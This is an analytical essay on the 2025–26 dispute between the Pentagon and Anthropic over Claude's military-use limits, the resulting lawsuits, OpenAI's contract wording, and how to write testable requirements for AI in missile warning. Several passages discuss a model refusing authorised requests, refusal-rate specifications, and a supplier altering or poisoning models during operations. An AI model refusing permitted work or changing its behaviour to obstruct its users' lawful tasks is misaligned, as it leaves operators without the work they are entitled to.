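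Taking weapons off alert could create a different danger. If two countries stored their warheads apart from their missiles, each might rush to put them back in a crisis, and the side that finished first would have an advantage. Keeping the missiles ready but not planning to launch them on warning avoids that race. It also needs no treaty, although the other side couldn't verify it. Russia might not follow. Its 2024 nuclear policy lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia's silo and submarine missiles can launch within minutes.

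The hardest objection is that the first warheads might kill everyone entitled to order a response. This possibility led Lowther and McGiffin to propose a dead hand. Blair's 1993 recommendations would make the problem worse, because they would remove both early launch and the commanders' authority to act after losing contact. A government that gives up launch on warning therefore needs successors in several protected places and communications that can reach the submarines from any of them. It may also need to let a few senior officers act under strict conditions, including confirmed nuclear explosions and a failed search for any surviving successor. Those officers would have hours to check what had happened, so the need for speed would not justify replacing them with a machine.

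## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over a missile-attack question

The argument from speed also came up in a contract negotiation. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. During the talks, Emil Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. Pentagon officials later cited Amodei's reply as one reason the relationship broke down, but public accounts differ on the date, the missile, what Michael asked and how Amodei replied.

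### The terms under negotiation

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the lawsuits that followed the dispute, sets out the undisputed facts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers, and by January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

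In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Only the one on autonomous warfare is relevant to missile defence.

### The accounts side by side

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, gave the first public account of the missile exchange on the news site Semafor on 24 February. A few days later, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer referred to the same meeting but gave a different month and a different missile. CBS News described the Pentagon's worry in broader terms. Michael gave two more versions in March, one under oath and one in a post on X.

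| Who gave the account | Date of the exchange | What the question was about | Reported answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People familiar with the administration, to Albergotti | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles: if Claude could "thwart" them, would Anthropic refuse to help? | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack |
| People familiar with Anthropic's view, to Albergotti | The same | The same | Anthropic offered an exception for missile defence |
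| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January 2026 | An ICBM: could the military use Claude to "help shoot it down"? | "You could call us and we'd work it out" (the official's paraphrase) |
| Pentagon officials, in CBS News | Not given | Whether Anthropic's limits could obstruct "responding to" an ICBM | None reported |
| Michael, under oath, 24 March 2026 | 4 December 2025 | An exception to one of Anthropic's "redlines", with no missile mentioned | The Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" |
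| Michael, on X, March 2026 | Not given | An incoming missile attack that would kill millions of Americans | Amodei would "consider an exception" |

An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti it was "patently false" that Amodei had suggested the Pentagon ask the company's permission to intercept missiles. He added that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have allowed missile defence "and similar uses". Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February and, according to Albergotti, repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

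Two of these accounts could describe the same offer. Michael wrote in his post that Amodei was willing to consider an exception for a missile attack, and Anthropic says it offered an exception for missile defence. The accounts differ on whether Anthropic would write the exception into the contract beforehand or decide on it by telephone after a missile had been launched.

Both sides could be partly right. Michael's sworn account places the meeting on 4 December, the same day that the emails in which he and Amodei exchanged draft contract language begin. Every written draft could therefore have allowed missile defence even if Amodei's spoken answer that day was vaguer. Anthropic's denial is also about missiles, so it leaves open whether somebody at the company told the Pentagon to call about exceptions for other uses, which is all that Michael claimed under oath.

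It is not known exactly what Amodei said, whether there was one conversation or two, or what Michael imagined Claude would be doing during the attack. Michael wrote that 15 witnesses heard the reply, but the California court decided its case without a trial, so no lawyer questioned them there.

### What the question asked for

Each wording covers a different stretch of the nine steps from detection to counterstrike.

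| Wording | Steps it could cover | What Claude might be doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Help shoot it down" | 1 to 4 | Anything from writing tracking software in advance to firing the interceptor |
| "Thwart" the missiles | 1 to 4, and perhaps strikes on launchers that have not yet fired | The same, or finding the launchers |
| "Responding to" a launch | 3 to 9 | Anything from planning an interception to choosing targets for a nuclear counterstrike |

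"Help shoot it down" is the narrowest wording, since it at least rules out retaliation. The question about thwarting hypersonic missiles is only whether Anthropic would allow Claude to do it, which presupposes that Claude could. A language model is poorly suited to most of that work, so a useful first reply would have been to ask which part Claude was supposed to do, but none of the accounts records anyone asking this.

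"Responding" is the most dangerous of the three words because it can include a nuclear strike. Even careful writers switch between its meanings. Right after the question about shooting down an ICBM, The Philadelphia Inquirer's story described a situation in which speed could be critical to "detection and counterstrike". The Pentagon told the same reporters that it was not considering any policy to put the decision on nuclear weapons "in the hands of AI", so Michael was probably not asking about step 7, but someone who heard only the word "response" couldn't have known that.

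Anthropic's prohibition could apply only to automatic firing. At steps 1 to 3 Claude would supply information or proposals, and at step 4 a person might still approve each shot. Whether the prohibition covers automatic firing depends on its wording. The court describes a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare", while most news reports describe a ban on fully autonomous weapons. An interceptor that picks out and destroys a warhead by itself is an autonomous weapon, but it is harder to call it lethal because a warhead has nobody on board. The court's wording would arguably permit the interceptor, while the wording in most news reports would forbid it, so a written exception was worth having even if both sides thought missile defence was acceptable.

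### What "call us" could mean

Both the question and Amodei's reported answer are ambiguous. The worst reading for Anthropic is that an officer would have to telephone the company during an attack and wait for approval. By the time the officer had reached an executive and explained the situation, the chance of a boost-phase interception would probably have passed. If Amodei meant this, the Pentagon was right to be alarmed.

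He could also have meant a call in peacetime, when a customer who wants to do something the contract prohibits rings the supplier and the two negotiate an amendment. That may take weeks, but the commander knows the answer long before any attack. The exception Anthropic says it offered would have worked this way.

Or he could have meant technical help, which Anthropic has given the government before. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. This kind of help is useful only when there is time to test a change, which there would not be with a missile in flight.

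The phrase "in real time" in Michael's sworn account fits approval during an operation. "Consider an exception" fits a contract amendment at least as well, and "we'd work it out" fits any of these readings. The official who gave that last phrase was summarising from memory, and changing a few words could have turned an offer to amend the contract into a demand for a veto.

### What the court record contains

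Anthropic's lawsuit in March 2026 put part of the negotiation on the public record. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei used them to explain why he thought Claude was unsuited to autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes and summarises these emails at length, and nothing in its account of them concerns a missile.

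In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In his sworn declaration of 24 March, he explained that he meant the meeting of 4 December and the remark about calling in real time, but he didn't say what the exception would be for, and he attributed the remark to "Anthropic leadership" without naming Amodei. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the decision chain beyond its usage policy.

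Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that the company had never wanted such a role. She said it had offered a clause stating that the licence gave Anthropic no "right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". Michael objected on X that she had attended only 20 minutes of four months of talks. His objection raises fair doubt about what she could have heard in December, but it doesn't affect the wording of the clause.

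The clause would have settled less than it seems to. Anthropic gave up any say over operations but still prohibited two uses of its product, so a commander whose operation required either use would still be in breach. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that prohibiting a use amounts to a veto over any operation that needs it.

The government's lawyers apparently left the missile story out of their sworn evidence, which counts somewhat against the most damaging version of it. They were defending the claim that Anthropic might endanger soldiers' lives, and an executive who wanted a telephone call before anyone shot down a missile would have been their best example. The omission doesn't prove that the exchange never happened, because the lawyers may have thought the story unhelpful once Anthropic had said publicly that it allowed missile defence.

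### Whether Anthropic could have switched Claude off

The missile question reflected a fear that Anthropic might interfere during a war. Michael warned in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. If it could, the wording of the contract would hardly matter, because the company could stop any operation it disliked.

The evidence showed that once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the model runs on systems that Anthropic can't enter. The company can't read the military's prompts, and it can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also can't send out a small update, as the maker of an ordinary program might. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before the Pentagon decides whether to use it. The district court treated all this as undisputed.

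The government changed its argument accordingly. On 17 March Michael had sworn that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions, and the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now worried that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model.

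A more realistic problem was that the model itself might refuse. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has fewer safeguards than the commercial one. It gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't block anything. The usage policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. An officer facing a missile could therefore have broken the contract and argued about it afterwards. But Anthropic also trains its models towards some kinds of behaviour and away from others, and a telephone call would not change a refusal that came from training.

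The Pentagon could check for this beforehand by giving the model a few hundred realistic missile-defence requests and counting the refusals. It would have to repeat the test for every new version, and the test would cover only the kinds of request the testers had thought of.

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took this remaining risk more seriously than Judge Lin did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on an AI news site, the majority noted Anthropic's statement that it had no "kill switch", but replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". This is a good reason to think that a supplier keeps some influence even without remote access, but it applies to every developer of language models, since they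 all train and release new ones.

### The Pentagon's best case

Commanders plan around tools they expect to work. If a contract prohibits a category of use and then lists exceptions, an officer with an unforeseen problem has to work out whether the prohibition applies and, if so, whether an exception does. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a senior Pentagon official told Albergotti. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior administration official argued that Anthropic's two prohibitions had considerable grey areas. The official thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses or to have Claude block some of them unexpectedly. The automatic interceptor is one such grey area, because one phrase allows it and another forbids it.

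The danger grows as the military comes to depend on a model. CBS News reported that Michael said at an event in February that the forces could get used to a company's models and then be "prevented from using" them in an urgent situation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) described defence leaders' alarm when they realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. In February Claude was one of very few models available for classified work, so the military could not easily replace it.

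Another argument for the government's side concerns accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with President Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. Voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but have no such power over Anthropic, so if authority belongs to whoever is accountable for a decision, a supplier has a weak claim to it.

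These arguments are strong against approval by telephone but weaker against limits agreed in advance, because the Pentagon can read those limits, test the product and buy something else if the limits are unacceptable. Armies routinely work within manufacturers' limits, such as an engine's maximum temperature, without considering them vetoes.

### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic answered that its limit on autonomous warfare was the same kind of limit as the engine's. Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that the company's proposals came from its understanding of "how these particular models behave", including their failures, and not from second-guessing military expertise. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The simulated crises described earlier lend this some support, because a change of language alone could change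 a Claude model's advice, and a weapon that chose its targets so inconsistently would fail any serious test.

The company could also point out that the restrictions had been in place since the military began using Claude. During that time the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and praised the model's performance. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

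This case has two difficulties. First, a limit based on reliability should change as the model does, but a prohibition in a two-year contract stays fixed, and Claude has improved a great deal since January 2026. Second, the Pentagon runs its own tests and knows the mission better than Anthropic does, so it isn't obvious that the supplier should make the final decision on whether a system is good enough.

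The exception for missile defence also raises the question of why Anthropic would let Claude automate interception if the model was too unreliable to control weapons. The best answer is that a mistaken interception usually does less harm than a mistaken strike on people, although this is less certain when the target is a rocket that has just taken off. Nobody has explained what Anthropic's "similar uses" would have included.

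The engine comparison fits mass surveillance even less well. Anthropic raised a concern about performance when it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended. But it also argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that objection would apply even if Claude worked perfectly.

### Misunderstanding and real disagreement

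A few facts could have settled some of the dispute. Reading the drafts would have shown whether the contract allowed missile defence. Whether Anthropic could switch off Claude was a technical question, and Judge Lin concluded that the company could readily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake if anyone had raised the concern with it before acting.

A second, similar dispute arose after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a defence software company that supplied Claude to the military, what part Claude had played. According to Albergotti, a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The court record doesn't show whether the employee was asking about ethics, law or the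 model's performance. Michael nevertheless cited the incident as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working in a war.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who sets the limits, and clearer wording would not have resolved that. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, so even a perfect exception for missile defence would have left Anthropic with two prohibitions that he didn't accept. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic would not drop both prohibitions in return for an assurance that the Pentagon would obey the law.

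Even so, on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The only change he still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause on the bulk collection of data. He later swore that Anthropic would not agree to the terms the Pentagon needed, but his email suggests that by March the two sides were not divided over missiles or autonomous weapons.

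Missile defence probably mattered more as a test of the relationship. According to The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, Michael said that the dispute grew out of a debate over AI in Golden Dome and that he needed "a reliable, steady partner". He repeated the point in a podcast, using the example of a 90-second deadline discussed earlier. He seems to have wanted an immediate yes, and to have thought that a supplier that answered with conditions, however sensible, might hesitate in a war. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, similarly said that the Pentagon doubted that Anthropic would be a reliable vendor, and that Anthropic worried that the Pentagon would misuse its technology.

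### The ultimatum and the lawsuits

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. According to a second report in Fortune (2026), Anthropic also rejected the Pentagon's last compromise, saying its "legalese" would let officials disregard the safeguards "at will".

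Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He made the designation formal under two laws on 3 March, the day before Michael's "very close" email. Challenges under one of those laws must go to the D.C. Circuit, according to the legal news site Lawfare, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

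Anthropic won the first case. Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also noted that the Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Michael had written this assessment instead, while negotiating the contract. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

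Anthropic lost the second case. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the designation, in an order published by Reason (2026), and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant. The majority came closest to the missile question when it described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, in a passage quoted by Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

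The two rulings can stand together because the laws define the risk differently, and the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the law in her case. In practice, the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

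The Pentagon's technology chief said in September that 90 per cent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Other parts of the government have kept talking to the company. In April Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. News reports from around the same time, cited in the California judgment, said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

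## How contracts and requirements can state what an AI system may do

Much of the dispute was about whether the Pentagon "could" use Claude for missile defence, and that word can mean four things. The law may permit the use, and so may the supplier's contract. The model may do the task when an officer asks. Finally, the military may have tested the system for that task and authorised people to rely on it. A use is ready for service only if all four are true, and none of them implies another. These invented cases show how they come apart:

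| Use | Does the law permit it? | Does the contract? | Will the model do it? | Has the military tested and authorised it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An officer pastes secret radar data into a public chatbot | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| A model fires interceptors automatically under a contract that bans autonomous weapons | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| A planner asks for ways to disable an enemy airfield, and the newest version of the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No | Only the old version |
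| A warning crew starts using a general-purpose model to summarise missile tracks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last case may be the most dangerous, because the crew would meet no obstacle. An officer who sees a refusal at least knows that something is wrong, although the refusal may only reflect how the developer trained the model.

### What "any lawful use" permits

In the AI strategy he signed on 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the Department of War must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

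That instruction removes the contract as a separate limit. In the same memorandum, Hegseth also put pressure on testing. He listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. His reason was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

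When the contract no longer limits how the military uses an AI system, the limits depend more on the law, which barely covers autonomous weapons. The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use*, written in consultation with a national security lawyer, found that only Pentagon policy, mainly Directive 3000.09, specifically regulates such weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, and on a plain reading the new board could waive parts of it, though Hegseth didn't mention the directive.

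An "any lawful use" clause has one advantage for people who want stricter limits. If Congress bans a use, the ban applies to every contract with that clause at once, without renegotiation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If Congress enacts it, "any lawful use" will no longer include step 7.

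### What Anthropic and OpenAI exclude

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists Anthropic's two exclusions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei defines the second as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": its technology may not carry out mass domestic surveillance, "direct autonomous weapons systems", or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those of a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The contract wording published on the same page sets narrower limits. It permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from *independently* directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars the system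 from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules.

The table applies the published words to the nine steps. The companies' full contracts might settle some of the open cells.

| Step | "Any lawful use" | Anthropic's exclusions | OpenAI's contract wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3. Detect, track, propose an interception | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
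| 4. Fire, with a person approving each shot | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 4. Fire automatically | Permitted if the weapon meets department policy | Excluded, apart from the missile-defence exception Anthropic says it offered | Open: does policy require "human control"? |
| 5 and 6. Judge the attack, advise leaders | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, but not for the department's intelligence agencies |
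| 7. Decide on a counterstrike | Open: Congress has stated a policy but no ban | Open | Excluded while policy requires a human's approval |
| 8. Transmit the order | Permitted if a person approves it | Permitted | Permitted if a person approves it |
| 9. Launch without crews | Open | Open if a person chose the targets | Open: is carrying out an order a "decision"? |

Anthropic's definition of a fully autonomous weapon leaves a surprising gap at step 7. If a model chose the counterstrike and human crews launched it, people would still be engaging the targets, so the definition arguably wouldn't cover it. Amodei surely didn't mean to permit this. He was writing about battlefield weapons, and a separate sentence about nuclear decisions would close the gap. His definition is also unclear about human-on-the-loop systems, because their supervisors are not "entirely" out of the loop.

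OpenAI's wording is stronger at step 7 and weaker at step 4. Directive 3000.09 requires "human judgment", which may not be the same as human control. The Pentagon could therefore argue that no policy requires human control of an automatic interceptor, in which case OpenAI's limit would not apply to the interceptor.

OpenAI says that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this appears wrong. Their reading fits the text better, because the only dated reference to the directive is in a sentence about testing, while the limit on weapons refers to policy without a date. The difference began to matter in practice in June, when the president ordered an update of the directive.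 A drafter who wanted to freeze the rule could write "as the directive stood on 25 January 2023" into the limit itself.

OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that Anthropic considered the same solution and rejected it because networked drones can take instructions from a distant data centre. This objection is even stronger for missile defence, where software on the ground already chooses the targets and a signal can cross the United States and back in about a tenth of a second. A cloud model could therefore choose targets and order launches with no AI on board the interceptor.

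Cloud deployment gives OpenAI a means of enforcement that Anthropic lacked. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update, and says it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines. But because OpenAI could update a filter during a war, it has more power to interfere than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something close to the remote influence it had wrongly claimed Anthropic had.

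### What the released contracts show

Outsiders can check little of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, released through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. All four companies agreed in 2025 to build prototypes and refine models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". They also agreed to brief officials on the risks of future models and take part in simulated crises.

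The government redacted the descriptions of later additions to the work. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, which covers classified networks, provides for company engineers to work alongside military commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

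One document calls for OpenAI to supply national security models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both call it a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the language and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. The section with the same heading in the February amendment is entirely redacted, so the public can't compare the two.

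A low refusal rate is a poor specification because it doesn't show which requests the model refused. Suppose a military model receives 1,000 requests, of which 950 are legitimate and 50 are forbidden. A model that refuses exactly the 50 forbidden requests has a refusal rate of 5 per cent, but so does one that refuses 50 legitimate requests and carries out all the forbidden ones. A model that never refuses has the lowest possible rate and also carries out all 50 forbidden requests.

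Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". The Pentagon may also have wanted to avoid refusals like those of the consumer version of ChatGPT, which declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That is sensible for the public but would make the model useless to a military planner. To meet both concerns, a contract could require the model to refuse fewer than, say, 1 per cent of authorised requests and to carry out fewer than 1 per cent of forbidden ones. Somebody would then have to specify which requests are authorised and which are forbidden.

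### Broad wording and specific wording

The Pentagon has good reasons not to write a list of permitted uses into a contract. Nobody can foresee every use over a two-year agreement, especially when the models change every few months. The list could also reveal military plans, and a commander who needs an exception may have to tell the supplier about a secret operation.

Nobody can test a model for "all lawful uses", because the list is endless. The acceptable error rate also depends on how often people use the system. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, one person familiar with the companies' negotiations asked whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour might be too much. If the three million people whom Hegseth wants to give AI models each sent one request a day, unpredictable behaviour would occur about three times a day. If a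 crew used a summariser 100 times a day, it would occur about once in 27 years. Specific wording also helps investigators determine after an accident whether the model failed, an officer misused it, or someone approved it for the wrong task.

Companies can benefit from vagueness too. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military policies. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she argues that no leading AI company has a coherent policy on military use. The policies are vague and change often, which in her view preserves "optionality" for the companies' leaders. OpenAI prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021 and dropped that rule in 2024.

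Shoker singles out the word "direct" in OpenAI's red line. An OpenAI model was part of a trial in which software turned spoken commands into digital instructions for a swarm of drones. Whether the model was helping to direct a weapon depends on whether one considers the model alone or the whole system. The same problem would arise at step 4. If an officer says "engage track fourteen" and the model passes on "forty", the officer chose the target, but the model's mistake sent the interceptor towards a different track.

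Her criticism of the published policies is persuasive, but it may be less fair to the contracts, which could be more precise in the parts the government redacted. The Pentagon is also responsible for some of the vagueness. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's earlier drafts for Anthropic softened several commitments with "as appropriate", and that the Pentagon offered to remove the phrase only on the last day.

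A contract can be broad if a more specific document governs each use. The contract could permit missile defence in general, and the military would write a requirement for each system before putting it into service.

### From a vague need to a testable requirement

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, under which conditions, how reliably and on whose authority. "Claude should help in a missile attack" is a need. To turn it into a requirement, engineers ask who would use the system, for which task, with what information, and what result would count as a failure. They keep asking until two people who read the requirement and watch the same test would agree on whether the system had passed. Such agreement requires definitions of words such as "help", "fast", "reliable" and "appropriate".

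Sentence patterns make gaps easier to notice. In 2009 Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce published a set called EARS, in which "while" introduces a state, "when" an event and "if" something unwanted. The need above might become two requirements:

- While the warning system is running, when a crew member asks for a summary, the summariser shall display one within five seconds that covers every current track.
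- If a sensor's data are more than ten seconds old, then the summariser shall name that sensor in its first sentence.

Engineers then check whether the system meets the written requirement (verification) and whether meeting that requirement helps the people who use the system (validation). A summariser could pass every accuracy test and still fail validation because crews stop looking at the radar data. OpenAI's contract wording requires both checks, so that systems "perform as intended in realistic environments", but testers can't check for this until someone has written down what the Pentagon intends.

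The Senate committee's draft would add some of the missing detail for autonomous weapons and military AI. It would require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system records how it selects targets. Testers would check the system against adversaries who adapt, and a central register would collect failures and near misses. For nuclear command, the Federation of American Scientists recommends measuring how much a system invents when given data like those it would receive in use. Some of that data is secret, so a developer's public test results can't replace the military's own.

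### A requirement for a model that summarises missile tracks

This example is for an LLM that helps a warning crew read the tracker's output. All the figures are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Function | Summarise the current tracks. It does not judge whether an attack is under way. |
| Inputs | Tracker output and sensor status reports, each labelled with its source, its time, and "live" or "exercise". No news, email or intelligence text. |
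| Output | At most 100 words, with a link from each sentence to the records behind it. |
| Forbidden outputs | A probability of attack, advice to fire or retaliate, a track that no sensor reported, or a command to another system. |
| Response time | Three seconds for 99 per cent of requests. After five seconds, the display shows the plain table of tracks instead. |
| Error limits | It invents or omits a track in fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries, and misstates a sensor's condition in fewer than 1 in 1,000. |
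| When uncertain | If sensors disagree, the first sentence says so and does not guess which is right. |
| When offline | The crew sees the table of tracks and a notice. Crews work one shift in ten without the summariser. |
| Who may act on it | The crew may use it to find records. Nobody may report an attack or fire an interceptor on the summary alone. |
| Who may change it | The officer responsible for the warning system, after a new test. The supplier can't change the model or its instructions alone. |

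Different parts of the requirement need different checks. Inspectors can confirm that the summariser sends no commands by checking that it has no connection to the launchers, which is more convincing than any number of test runs. The rule against email and news text removes an easy route for hidden instructions. To check the error limits statistically, using the earlier calculation for false alarms, testers would need about 30,000 summaries with no invented or missing track, or about 47,000 if the test plan allowed one failure.

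Those summaries must also cover a range of conditions, because thirty thousand from quiet nights would reveal little about how the system performs in a mass attack. The testers would need a batch each for space launches, broken sensors, exercises and simulated raids. They would have to report the results for each batch separately, because the overall average could be good even if one batch went badly.

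An ordinary program can help the LLM meet the error limit by comparing the track numbers in the summary with those in the tracker's table and blocking any mismatch. If the LLM gets a track number wrong in one summary in 500 and the program catches 98 per cent of these errors, one summary in 25,000 will reach the crew with a wrong track number. Because the requirement specifies only the result, the engineers can choose how to achieve it.

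Part of this testing fits within Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. At three seconds each, one copy of the model can write 30,000 summaries in 25 hours. Trials with crews take much longer, because people have to work real shifts and get used to the system before anyone can measure their trust in it. The old version could stay in service during these trials.

A document like this would also have made the missile question much easier to answer. The Pentagon could have asked Anthropic whether the contract allowed the function in the first row, and a yes or no answer would have applied whether or not a missile was in flight.

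### A requirement for a model that advises on a counterstrike

Suppose the military wants a model for step 6 that sets out nuclear responses for the president. Part of the requirement looks similar. The model shall list every option in the approved plan and always include waiting. It shall show how long each option remains available, link each fact to its source, and give the same content when someone rewords the question. Testers can check all of this against an answer key.

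Contracts and requirements can't state what an AI system may do when it ranks strike options. Suppose an enemy has 200 warheads left. Option A would destroy 120 of them and kill 100,000 civilians, while option B would destroy 60 and kill 10,000. Option A destroys 60 more warheads and kills 90,000 more civilians, so ranking it first implies that destroying each extra warhead is worth at least 1,500 lives. That value could be too low if the enemy would otherwise fire those warheads at cities. If the enemy was about to stop, destroying them might save nobody and provoke another attack.

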